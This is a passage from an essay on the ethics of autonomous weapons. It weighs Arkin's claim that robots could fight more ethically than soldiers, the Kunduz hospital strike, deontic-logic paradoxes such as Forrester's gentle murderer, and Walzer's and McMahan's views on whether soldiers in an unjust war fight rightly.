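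But their main finding suggests that training can improve soldiers' conduct. In the winter of 2007–2008, officers in one brigade of about 3,500 led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers before the training with answers from 421 about three months after it. The share who said they had needlessly damaged property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Fewer soldiers also admitted hitting or kicking someone (3.3%, down from 6.1%), though that change could be due to chance.

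The training study had no control group, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Warner and colleagues address a different concern, that attitudes might have improved with time anyway, by pointing out that longer service in Iraq was associated with worse conduct. Even if the training had only half the effect the figures suggest, it took about an hour and required no new weapon. A fair test would compare the robot with soldiers who have had the training.

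Arkin's evidence also includes a human trait that may be a virtue, reluctance to kill. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% of them had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed these figures, but if the figures are even roughly right, many people have a reluctance to kill that a machine would lack. That reluctance mainly protects enemy soldiers, whose deaths do not count against a weapon in Arkin's comparison.

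### Bounded morality

Arkin limits his claim to particular missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He uses the term *bounded morality* to mean that a system keeps to moral standards only within the situations it was designed for. He would use the machines in intense wars between states but not in counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to meet civilians.

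This restriction is sensible, but it helps more with some of his examples than with others. Few civilians have reason to be in a demilitarised zone, though a sentry there would still have to recognise a defector. A sniper reveals himself by shooting, and microphones can help to locate him. Clearing rooms looks much harder. The mission may be narrow, with the machine entering a building to look for fighters, but the building could contain a family, a wounded man or someone trying to surrender in the dark.

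The restriction also weakens the comparison with soldiers. MHAT IV surveyed troops who were fighting insurgents among a civilian population, the kind of war Arkin wants to exclude. He would need to know how soldiers behave when they fight another army in places with few civilians. They probably have fewer opportunities to abuse anyone there, so the robot would have less room to improve on their behavior.

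Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, concedes that even this limited goal will not be quick or easy to reach. The "profound technological challenges" he lists include identifying targets and recognising people who are out of the fight. He supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, and would not oppose a ban if they proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

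### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them staff, according to the organisation (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Howard claims that a fully autonomous drone of Arkin's design, given the same task, "simply would not have fired at the hospital". He says that its orders would typically have included the coordinates of protected sites, and that it could have recognised a red cross or red crescent, which hospitals commonly paint on the roof.

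The official findings give this claim some support. KPBS (2016) reports that Afghan forces had supplied the right coordinates for the intended target, a building held by insurgents, and that the American commander on the ground had them relayed to the crew. After the aircraft changed course to avoid hostile fire, its targeting system malfunctioned. The crew then went by a physical description and chose the closest, largest building near a field, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system corrected itself and showed the intended target about 400 metres away. But the crew "remained fixated on the physical description", said General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*. This looks like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin describes.

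A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match, according to Campbell's account in The Washington Times (2015). A computer can easily check a set of coordinates against a list, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

Other findings count against Howard. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes that the aircraft left early, before anyone uploaded the coordinates of protected sites to its targeting system. A drone that left equally early would not have had the hospital on its list, so it would have lacked one of the main safeguards that Howard relies on. Arkin's governor would still have withheld fire if the target identification was too uncertain or if its orders did not cover the building, but neither check tests whether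 a building is a hospital. The drone could not have relied on the emblem either. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the hospital had no internationally recognised symbol readily visible to the crew at night.

A better design would keep the drone from attacking until it had loaded a current no-strike list. That would probably have saved the hospital, unless someone had waived the requirement for an urgent mission. But engineers could put the same check in a crewed aircraft, or have it trigger an alarm at Bagram. Kunduz therefore supports checking no-strike lists automatically much more strongly than it supports removing the crew. Arkin himself welcomes systems that would advise soldiers on ethics instead of replacing them.

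The case also differs from the abuses in the Iraq survey. Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the laws of war and their rules of engagement, but investigators found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital, so a machine's lack of anger would have made no difference. Once the firing had started, a drone with the wrong target would also have depended on people to stop it. MSF began calling American officials at about 2:19 a.m., eleven minutes after the first shots, but their messages did not halt the attack until about 2:38.

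### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

Critics of autonomous weapons, including Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, have long doubted that a machine could recognise surrender, usually arguing that it would have to work out what a person intends. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that this misreads the law, which protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Soldiers do this by laying down their arms, raising their hands or showing a white flag. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some existing systems already do. He is right that recognising surrender doesn't require reading minds. But a soldier trapped under rubble with one arm free may have trouble giving the standard signal, and another soldier might understand him anyway.

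Wounded soldiers are a harder case, because they remain lawful targets while they can still fight. Wood points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle, but a pilot overhead often cannot, and the law does not demand the same care from the pilot. Wood applies the same standard to autonomous weapons, so that what the law requires depends partly on a machine's sensors and distance from the fighting.

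This is a strong reply to the charge that these weapons are unlawful, but a weaker defence of Arkin's claim, because a weapon can comply with the law and still behave worse than the soldier it replaced. Suppose an army replaces infantry in a trench with a drone that cannot tell a dying man from one lying in ambush. If the drone shoots the dying man, the army may have broken no law, but an infantryman would have spared him.

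Civilians lose their protection only while they participate directly in the fighting, which may consist of keeping watch or using a phone to direct mortar fire. Wood accepts that a machine will often miss such participation. He suggests a program that treats everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, such as someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects. A robot can wait for that evidence because, as Arkin points out, it does not need to protect itself. But a shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters is also aiming at civilians, and a program that looks for weapons and where they point could take him for a fighter.

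Wood's broader complaint concerns definitions. He and many critics use the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which includes ships' missile defences and missiles that home in on enemy radar. He says most autonomous weapons in use or development are designed to destroy equipment, and a tank is much easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes. So it is wrong to say that autonomous weapons in general cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Wood argues that the law mainly governs how people use weapons, so a commander who sends a weapon that identifies targets poorly into a crowded town is at fault, though using the same weapon at sea may be lawful. His argument defeats the blanket objection, but it doesn't show that a robot can safely clear a house, which is one of Arkin's examples.

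Wood also describes a case in which he thinks the law would require an autonomous weapon. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and its importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because attackers must take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm.

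One might object that the drone would pick out a cleaner and shoot her, whereas the bomb would kill her only because she was nearby. Wood answers that the drone only executes a process. The commander is the attacker, and he is attacking the command centre in both cases. If these are the only options, the drone's lower death toll is a powerful reason to choose it. But Wood is comparing the drone with a bomb. If trained soldiers could raid the building, they would seldom mistake a mop for a rifle, and the choice would depend on how many soldiers would die.

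The drone also relies on people to judge proportionality. In Wood's example, someone has decided before launch that destroying the command centre is worth up to twenty civilian lives. That decision can go out of date. If the enemy's officers leave an hour later, destroying the building may gain very little, and a drone that has lost contact with its commander might not detect that they have gone. Keeping the flight short reduces this danger. To reassess proportionality itself, a machine would have to work out how the battle was going and what the enemy was likely to do next.

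### Which soldiers should it beat?

Howard understands Arkin's standard as the performance of the average soldier. A robot could beat that average and still behave worse than most soldiers. Suppose nine soldiers in ten never mistreat a civilian and the tenth does so ten times in a tour of duty. The average is one incident per soldier per tour. A robot responsible for one incident every two tours would halve that rate, but nine soldiers in ten would behave better. Robots running the same program may also all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

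Some critics go further and reject the comparison with soldiers. Soldiers can choose not to shoot civilians, so we may demand that they never do it deliberately or negligently, even though some will. An officer cannot excuse two negligent killings by showing that another unit would have committed three. On this view, an army that knowingly sends out a weapon likely to kill civilians unlawfully cannot defend itself by pointing to its soldiers' failings.

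Arkin can reply that using the machine saves the person who would have been the third victim. That matters a great deal, and a critic who refuses to count it should explain why. The reply is most convincing when an army has tried everything else. If better training or an automatic alarm would save the same person, the army doesn't need to accept the two killings by the machine.

Robots that behave better than soldiers also might not improve the conduct of the war as a whole. Arkin wants soldiers to remain on the battlefield, where they could still commit every abuse in the survey. A commander who trusts his robots might use them where he would previously have held back, so the number of attacks could rise while the harm from each one fell.

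### What a real comparison would need

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has begun a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. These would be more informative than the governor's demonstrations with the cemetery and the convoy, because evaluators could vary the difficulty and see where a system starts to fail. Someone would still have to decide which answers count as correct, and a good test score would not guarantee good conduct against an enemy trying to fool the sensors.

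Howard would build tests into the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires for new weapons. Experts would specify what each kind of weapon must be able to do. A missile such as the British Brimstone, which can choose its own targets within a set area, might only need to distinguish battle tanks from passenger vehicles. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to do much more. Manufacturers would show in realistic trials that their weapons meet these requirements, without revealing their designs. Howard recognises that letting each state certify its own weapons is the proposal's weak point.

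Armies are already fielding autonomous systems without waiting for such tests. Wood says that increasingly autonomous systems have been widely used in many roles in the war in Ukraine. Howard's article mentions a February 2023 press report that Russia had sent four Marker robots there, equipped to find and destroy targets by themselves, giving priority to tanks. Reports like these don't show how many civilians the technology kills or spares.

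Arkin, Howard and Wood offer no field comparison of civilian harm from autonomous weapons and from soldiers on similar missions, so the claim that the machines would behave better is still a forecast. Testing it would require similar targets and terrain, a record of when the machines and the soldiers held their fire, and investigators who could reach the sites. Even counting the dead is difficult. At Kunduz, American investigators first put the toll at 30 or more, MSF later raised it to 42, and Central Command said that nobody had independently verified the figures.

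Suppose researchers overcome all this, and years of matched missions show that the invader's aircraft killed one civilian for every five its pilots killed. The invader would have a strong reason to use the aircraft instead of the pilots, and people in the towns under attack would be right to prefer it. But the study would have compared two ways of carrying out the invasion and left out the option of not invading. Arkin himself says that peace is always preferable to war, and he applies his argument only where human restraint has failed, as the invader's did in this war.

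## Can rules about how to do something make it right to do it?

An invader whose forces spare civilians is obeying rules about how to do something it should not be doing. Such rules are common in everyday life. A library may require you to return a book on time and to pay a fine if you don't. Once the book is late you ought to pay, but paying does not mean you were entitled to keep it.

The duty to pay is what philosophers call a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, because it applies when someone has broken, or is breaking, another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that people need such rules because most of us neglect our duties from time to time, and it still matters what we do then. Won (2021) calls them indispensable in moral, social and legal discourse. Some rules of conduct have this form for an aggressor. It ought not to attack its neighbour,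 but if it does, it ought to choose the weapons that endanger the fewest civilians.

Nobody would infer from a fine for overdue library books that people ought to return them late. But the simplest formal logic of obligation leads to conclusions like this. It helps to see where that reasoning goes wrong before asking what a weapon's rules can justify.

### Jones and his neighbours

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard system adds to ordinary logic an operator O, read as "it ought to be that". To interpret it, logicians imagine a set of acceptable worlds, in which people meet all their obligations. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world. The system also assumes that obligations never conflict, so Op and O¬p cannot both be true.

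In 1963, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four sentences that this system cannot handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* translates them like this, except that the letter h here stands for Jones going to help and t for his telling the neighbours:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | Oh |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(h → t) |
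| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬h → O¬t |
| He does not go. | ¬h |

These sentences describe an ordinary lapse and seem consistent, but together they produce a contradiction in the system. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell them if he goes, so the system yields Ot (he ought to tell them). He does not go, and he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, so the system also yields O¬t (he ought not to tell them).

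Moving the O to the front of the rule about staying at home, making it O(¬h → ¬t), removes the contradiction but leaves the rule empty. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any claim about what happens if he stays at home is true there by default. The system would also yield the opposite rule, O(¬h → t). A logic that considers only worlds where everyone behaves well therefore provides no useful guidance for people who behave badly.

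### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a more disturbing version in 1984. Another philosopher, Hector-Neri Castañeda, called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic. As Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, explains, it starts from two modest assumptions about the law, that it forbids all murder and that a violent murder is worse than a gentle one. Let m mean that Smith murders his victim and g that he does so gently. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

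1. Smith ought not to murder: O¬m.
2. If Smith murders, he ought to murder gently: m → Og.
3. Smith does murder: m.
4. So Smith ought to murder gently: Og.
5. Anyone who murders gently murders: g → m.
6. So Smith ought to murder: Om.
7. But Smith ought not to murder, and obligations cannot conflict, so there is a contradiction.

The step to "Smith ought to murder" relies on a rule of the standard system: if p logically implies q, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true. The rule seems harmless, because if Smith murders gently in every acceptable world, he murders in every acceptable world. But Forrester suspected that the rule was at fault, and an older puzzle supports him. Suppose you ought to help a man who was robbed. Helping him implies that the robbery happened, so by the same rule the robbery ought to have happened.

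Dropping the rule would prevent the conclusion that Smith ought to murder. But it would leave the unconditional claim that he ought to murder gently, which a murderer could quote in his defence. A better solution would stop the argument before it reaches that claim.

Logicians have not agreed on a solution to this puzzle. Joaquin thinks it is badly formulated, because obligations attach to commands ("Smith, do this") rather than to descriptions of what Smith does. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) treats such puzzles as "sanity checks" for any system of reasoning about norms. In one of its examples, fences are forbidden, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Since a white fence is a fence, the standard system again generates a duty to have what is forbidden.

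### The best of what remains

One of the most popular remedies treats "if you murder, you ought to do it gently" as a single conditional obligation. Logicians write it O(g/m), meaning "g ought to be the case given m". *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) describes a version by the philosopher David Lewis, which ranks possible worlds from best to worst according to some system of values. O(g/m) is true if g is true in all the best worlds where m is true.

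In Forrester's case, the best worlds contain no murder, the next best contain a gentle murder, and the worst contain a violent one. So Smith ought not to murder. Given that he murders, he ought to do it gently, since the best of the murder worlds are the gentle ones. But it is false that he ought unconditionally to murder gently, because he murders nobody in the best worlds overall. His murdering someone doesn't change this ranking, and the argument stops at step 4.

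In Lewis's system, O(A/A), or "given A, it ought to be that A", is true whenever A is possible. So given that Smith murders, it "ought" to be that he murders, but only because he does so in every world still under consideration. That is clearly not a defence of murder, and neither is "given that he murders, he ought to do it gently".

Loewer and Belzer think Lewis's system is incomplete because people also need to know what they ought to do in their present situation, so they add time to it. As events unfold, the ideal courses of history become unattainable, and a person's actual obligation at any moment is to bring about one of the "best histories that remain". While Jones can still go to his neighbours, he ought to tell them he is coming, but once it is too late to go, he ought not to tell them.

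The timing matters because people can abuse the word "given". If Smith has decided to murder but hasn't yet done it, he still has a duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, using the example of a promise, that deciding to break a duty does not remove it, because the person can still change their mind. Otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by firmly intending to ignore it.

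### A clean war of aggression

The invading state from the earlier example can stay out of the war, fight within the rules of conduct, or fight and commit atrocities. Assume these options run from best to worst. Let w mean that the state fights and c mean that its forces keep to the rules.

In the best worlds overall, the state stays out, so O¬w is true. Among the worlds where it fights, the best are those where it fights cleanly, so O(c/w) is also true. But "the state ought to fight a clean war", O(w ∧ c), is false. The weaker claim that it may fight one is also false, because Lewis's system permits only what happens in at least one of the best worlds. A clean campaign is permissible only if we take the war as given and exclude the option of staying out.

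When Arkin's ethical governor approves a strike, the approval is at most a conditional permission. It means that, given this mission and these orders, the attack breaks none of the coded rules. Someone who later reports that "the strike was permissible" has dropped the condition, much as happens in step 4 of Forrester's argument.

The aircraft can hold fire on a particular target, as it does when there are patients behind the wall. But the rules that make it hold fire concern only how it fights. Holding fire is different from staying out of the war, which is not among the software's options. If civilians were near every target one day and the aircraft never fired, it would still have flown for the invader, which might shell the same guns an hour later.

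Other designs for rule-following machines have a similar structure. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents two algorithms for agents that learn by trial and error to pursue an objective. One checks whether a policy meets the agent's obligations, and the other adjusts the policy if it doesn't. The aim is a policy that maximises the agent's utility subject to those obligations. Both algorithms are useful, but an agent can satisfy the constraints on a mission without anyone having shown that the mission is worth pursuing.

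*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes Forrester's own case as a short program. In every world where Smith kills, he kills gently, and worlds where he does not kill remain possible. This avoids the paradox by excluding violent killings. A filter like this permits both gentle killing and not killing, so it needs a ranking or another rule to show that not killing is better.

The war is already a fact when the aircraft's software starts to calculate. In Loewer and Belzer's system, whatever can no longer be changed now ought to be so, because it is true in every history that is still possible. They acknowledge this odd consequence, using the example that Hitler's murder of millions of Jews is now unalterable, so by their formula it now "ought to be" that he murdered them. They accept this for someone deciding what to do next, who cannot change the past. For judging what people did,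 they add another operator that refers to an earlier time, when the matter was still open. Judged from that time, Hitler ought not to have done it.

People judging the aircraft's mission can likewise look back to the week before the invasion. They also need not treat the war as fixed now, because the invader's government can still order a withdrawal on the tenth day of fighting. Withdrawing is probably ethically better than continuing to fight within the rules. A government that says "given that we are at war" is treating its own continuing choice as something outside its control.

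### More ethical than what?

Calling an act "ethical" usually means that it meets a standard, while calling it "more ethical" than another only compares the two. A bridge that can carry two tonnes is stronger than one that can carry one, but neither is strong enough for a ten-tonne lorry. Ranking acts from best to worst also does not show which of them, if any, meet the standard, because one could rank three frauds as well as three generous gifts.

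Suppose an invasion would kill 10,000 people if the army committed atrocities and 2,000 if it didn't. Weapons that prevented the atrocities would save 8,000 lives. Their makers could truthfully advertise this, but they probably wouldn't mention that the invasion would still kill 2,000 people who would have lived if the state had not invaded.

A defender of such rules can accept all this and still have a strong case. The 8,000 people matter just as much if the war that threatens them is unjust. A patient in the hospital needs protection from bombs no matter who started the war, and she can't wait for the two governments to agree on who did. If the engineers can't stop the war but can make the bombing less deadly, refusing to help because the war is wrong might lead to her death.

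A wrongdoer who spares civilians also does less wrong than one who doesn't. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 2*, a set of teaching notes on deontic logic, points out that we often distinguish better and worse ways of breaking a duty when we assign blame or punishment. A commander who reasons that the invasion is already a crime, so he may as well shell the hospital, is making a terrible mistake, because shelling it would be a further wrong with its own victims.

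Some rules of conduct apply unconditionally, unlike second-best rules, which apply only when someone is going to do wrong anyway. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) gives the example of a "considerate assassin". Normally one should not offer people cigarettes, because smoking harms them, but the assassin should offer his victim one before killing him. That advice makes sense only because he is going to kill. By contrast, "Do not bomb hospitals" applies to everyone all the time, and a state at peace already obeys it.

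These are excellent reasons to want the rules, and to prefer a weapon that follows them to an otherwise identical one that doesn't. But they are only reasons to fight one way rather than another. Saving 8,000 lives is a reason for the state to choose the clean campaign over the atrocious one, but not over peace.

### Where the comparison with murder breaks down

Murder is wrongful killing by definition, so "you ought not to murder" has no exceptions. Some wars may be justified, and "you ought not to fight" can therefore have exceptions. Suppose the invaded state faces an enemy that would massacre its people if it gave in. For that state, fighting cleanly might rank above not fighting, with an atrocious defence at the bottom. The same logic then gives different results for the two sides:

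| Claim | Invader | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| It ought to stay out of the fighting. | True | False |
| If it fights, it ought to fight cleanly. | True | True |
| It may fight a clean war. | False | True |

The conditional rule is true of both, so following it perfectly does not show which side may fight.

The defender's case also differs logically from Smith's. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes both Forrester's murderer and an example about a dog called Fido. You ought not to kill Fido, but you ought to if he is attacking a child. Killing him then does not violate the duty not to kill him, because something more important overrides it. Smith's duty not to murder is never overridden, so he violates it however gently he kills. If the defender's war is justified, its duty not to fight is overridden as the duty to Fido was, but the invader's duty still holds however cleanly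 it fights.

Restraint in war usually does more good than gentleness in murder, because Smith's victim dies either way, while an army that follows the rules spares many people. The analogy therefore understates the value of the rules of conduct, though it still correctly implies that they cannot make it right to fight.

A good cause also does not prevent particular killings from being murder. In 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe protested against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, explains that in her view Truman had authorised the mass murder of Japanese civilians by approving the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One can agree with her and still think that the United States was right to fight Japan, which had attacked it.

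Smith both decides to kill and does the killing, so his gentleness cannot excuse his decision. The analogy with war is weakest here, because a government decides to invade and the people who then fight may have had no say in it. If the duty not to invade binds only the government, a soldier who follows the rules of war while fighting for the invader might be doing nothing wrong, as Michael Walzer and other traditional theorists hold. The philosopher Jeff McMahan and other revisionists reply that the soldier also has a choice about whom he kills.

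## Can anyone fight rightly in an unjust war?

Suppose a conscript in the invading army had no say in the decision to annex the province, shoots only at enemy soldiers, and treats his prisoners decently. According to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern defence of the traditional theory, he does nothing wrong, and neither do the defending soldiers who shoot back. This doctrine is called the moral equality of combatants. If it is true, combatants on either side may have no moral duty in fighting beyond following the rules of conduct.

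### Walzer's case for equality

Walzer calls the justice of a war and the justice of conduct in it "logically independent". If soldiers can fight rightly without a just cause, their permission to kill must come from something else.

Walzer uses the danger that soldiers pose to explain both why they may shoot each other and why neither side may shoot civilians. On his account, everyone starts with a right not to be attacked, and people lose it by bearing arms effectively, because they then threaten others, even if they have done nothing wrong. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, explains that "innocent" in this tradition means harmless rather than blameless. A civilian who cheers for the invasion is innocent in this sense, while a conscript who hates it is not.

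Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, describe a soldier's permission to shoot as only a privilege. This means that he does no wrong by shooting, but his enemy has no duty to let him, so both sides can have the permission at once.

Walzer raises the obvious objection himself. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is a murderer, even though the guard threatened his life. Since Walzer also thinks that aggression is a crime, he has to explain why an invading soldier may shoot a defender who is aiming at him.

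Walzer's main answer is that nobody forces the thief to rob the bank, whereas states use every kind of pressure to fill their armies. Once fighting is a legal obligation and a patriotic duty, he says, a soldier's personal choice effectively disappears. The soldier also fights as a member of a political community whose leaders are responsible for the decision to go to war. Finally, Walzer points out that war, unlike robbery, has rules.

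This fits much of what people think about soldiers. Armies hold enemy prisoners until the war ends instead of trying them for murder, and few people would call a dead nineteen-year-old conscript a criminal. But Walzer doesn't apply the doctrine consistently. He sympathises with General Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general during the Second World War. As Barry and Christie point out, Eisenhower blamed the man for taking part in the war at all, and Walzer's theory says soldiers cannot be blamed for that. Walzer could reply that a general has more choice than a private. But then blame for the war would depend on how much each soldier knew and how free he was to refuse to fight, and some privates could have refused too.

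### Why resisting an attack does not make you liable

McMahan denies that people lose their right not to be killed merely by posing a threat. Suppose a villain attacks you without excuse, and you can save your life only by using lethal force. When you fight back, you threaten his life. If that made you liable to be killed, his own crime would have made it permissible for him to kill you in self-defence. Hobbes accepted this conclusion, but hardly anyone else does.

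Soldiers who resist an invasion are in the same position. They threaten the invaders only because the invaders have attacked them, so on McMahan's view they keep their right not to be killed.

The opening hours of a war raise another problem for Walzer. An army attacked by surprise may be asleep in its barracks, not mobilised and with no plans to fight anyone. Its soldiers aren't threatening anybody, so by Walzer's test they should be immune from attack. If they count as threats because they would fight if attacked, so do many civilians. If instead the surprise attack is wrong but the same soldiers may be attacked once they begin to mobilise, an aggressor could make its invasion permissible by giving them enough warning to start mobilising.

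McMahan proposes a different test, under which people become liable to be killed by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. He illustrates it with a villain who implants a device in a sleeping woman's brain that forces her to hunt you down. The villain is later bedridden and can't call her off. McMahan thinks that if you could survive only by killing one of them, you should kill the villain, even though the woman is the one attacking you.

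A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. A careful driver whose car swerves into a pedestrian's path through bad luck has some responsibility for the danger, because she chose to drive. Similarly, an invading conscript can be liable even if he has good excuses, though the excuses reduce the harm that defenders may do to him. McMahan thinks that in the first American war against Iraq, coalition forces may have had to accept extra risks to spare Iraqi conscripts, but not to spare the well-paid volunteers of the Republican Guard.

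An unjust combatant therefore has very few legitimate targets. Everyone agrees that he may not attack civilians, and McMahan adds that he may not attack the soldiers defending them. When the invader's aircraft destroys the artillery in the open field, its software correctly classifies the crews as combatants, but McMahan would still say that the invader had no right to attack them.

McMahan thinks Walzer's points about coercion show only that many soldiers deserve little or no blame, since a person can have an excellent excuse for doing something impermissible. He also thinks the existence of rules doesn't show that fighting is permissible. He repeats a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother was travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits stopped her boat. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of two rings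 to keep. The bandits followed their rule, but they still had no right to the other ring.

### What can outweigh the death of a civilian?

McMahan asks why military advantage, which the law weighs against civilian harm, should count as something good. Capturing a bridge has no moral value in itself. Its value depends on what it helps the army do next. If the army goes on to conquer a country it has no right to rule, capturing the bridge helps to bring about something bad. The deaths of civilians near the bridge would then be a bad side effect of achieving a bad aim, with no good to outweigh them.

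An example in *War Crimes and Immoral Action in War* (McMahan, 2013) suggests that the benefits of conquest to the conquerors shouldn't count when judging whether its harms are proportionate. A nephew plans to kill his uncle for a large inheritance, knowing that his aunt will grieve. If the nephew's gain counted, it might outweigh the harm to two elderly people and make the killing proportionate. The killing would still violate the uncle's rights, but McMahan thinks it is perverse to count the inheritance at all.

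Counting the lives of the invading soldiers doesn't help much either. They could usually save themselves by withdrawing or surrendering, which they ought to do anyway. Most people also think a soldier may kill ten or even a hundred enemies to save one comrade, so they evidently aren't just comparing the lives at stake in the battle.

McMahan also finds it odd that, on the traditional view, a war can be disproportionate even though every attack in it is proportionate. This is because traditional theorists count a wrongful conquest as a harm when they judge the whole war, but as the source of military advantage when they judge each attack. They can reply that these are separate tests for separate people, since a gunner cannot assess a whole war every time he fires. That is a good reason to give gunners a simpler rule, but it doesn't explain why a wrongful conquest should justify endangering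 a civilian.

McMahan originally claimed that only the goods contained in a just cause could count toward justifying the killing in a war. Hurka defends a similar restriction in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. He argues that if a war happens to end a global recession, that benefit cannot help to justify the killing. In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) calls his own earlier argument "badly mistaken", partly because it conflated two kinds of proportionality. *Narrow* proportionality limits how much harm one may do to people who are liable to some harm, and *wide* proportionality limits the harm to people who are not liable to it.

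He now accepts that other morally good effects can count in the wide calculation. If a war of conquest also happened to stop an epidemic, the lives saved might count for something. He therefore no longer says that a war without a just cause is disproportionate in principle, but he thinks that virtually all such wars are disproportionate in practice, because they kill so many people who have done nothing to lose their rights.

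### The exceptions

McMahan allows unjust combatants to use force in a few situations. The clearest is when the defenders are about to do something wrong, such as shelling a city in the invader's country to terrorise its people into surrendering. The invader's pilots may bomb the guns, because the gunners have made themselves liable to attack and bombing them would save innocent lives. If the pilots could stop the shelling by ending their own side's war, they ought to do that instead, but a few pilots can rarely end a war in time.

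An unjust war can also acquire a just aim, such as rescuing a minority from a massacre, and soldiers may be morally permitted to pursue that aim. Attacking people who are not liable to attack might also be the lesser evil if it prevented a far greater harm.

McMahan even describes an unjust war in which the invading army might break no rule of conduct. The army marches towards a capital without meeting resistance. It learns that the defenders are about to launch a nuclear weapon at the largest city in the army's home country, destroys the missile site with one conventional strike, and goes home. The example is so unusual that it supports his claim about ordinary wars, because an army conquering a country cannot spend most of its time preventing the defenders' crimes.

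### The convoy with the sides exchanged

This disagreement matters for programmed weapons, such as the drone in the earlier convoy simulation. Arkin's ethical governor let the drone drop a bomb that endangered people in a taxi because it scored the convoy's military necessity as 2 and the expected collateral damage as low.

The case can be run twice with identical inputs, including the mission file's order to engage enemy convoys, the certainty of the target identification, and the locations of the hospital, the flats and the taxi. In the first run, the drone belongs to a country defending itself and the convoy carries invaders. In the second, the drone belongs to the invader and the convoy carries reinforcements for the defenders. The governor permits the bomb both times because it has no input for who attacked whom.

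| | Drone belongs to the defender | Drone belongs to the invader |
|---|---|---|
| The governor's decision | Drop the bomb | Drop the bomb |
| Walzer on the soldiers in the convoy | Legitimate targets | Legitimate targets |
| McMahan on the soldiers in the convoy | Generally liable to be killed | Generally not liable to be killed |
| Walzer on the people in the taxi | The convoy's military value may justify the risk | The convoy's military value may justify the risk |
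| McMahan on the people in the taxi | Resisting the invasion may justify the risk | The conquest cannot justify the risk |

On Walzer's view, the program should give the same answer in both runs. Any objection to the score of 2 or the damage estimate would apply equally to each. On McMahan's view, its answer in the second run is wrong. Even if its sensors and arithmetic are perfect, it approves killing people who are not liable to be killed and exposing bystanders to a risk that no good outweighs.

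McMahan's theory would require more than adding a field for the aggressor. If the defenders' convoy were on its way to massacre a village, the invader's drone might be permitted to stop it. In the first run, the invaders in the trucks might be frightened conscripts, and the defenders should then show them more restraint. A program that followed his theory would need information about what the soldiers were about to do and how responsible they were for it. This makes his theory much harder to code than Walzer's, but that isn't evidence that it is false.

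### What soldiers can know

Many people side with Walzer because soldiers cannot be sure who is in the right. Governments keep intelligence secret and lie about their motives. It seems unfair to say a soldier acts wrongly when he reasonably believes what his government tells him.

McMahan replies that ignorance normally excuses an action without making it permissible. Some philosophers hold that an act is permissible if it would be right given what the agent reasonably believes. If traditional theorists accepted this view, they would have to say that a pilot was permitted to bomb a children's hospital he reasonably believed was a munitions store. They usually want to hold soldiers to the rules of conduct more strictly than that.

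He also thinks that reasonable mistakes are rarer than they seem. Wars are seldom just on both sides and sometimes unjust on both, so most soldiers in history have probably fought for an unjust cause. Someone who knows this, and whose government is asking him to kill strangers, should look carefully into whether its cause is just. That seems right for an officer in a country with a free press, but it is less convincing for a recruit who has heard only one account of the world since childhood and can't learn from a historical average whether his own war is just.

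### Orders and institutions

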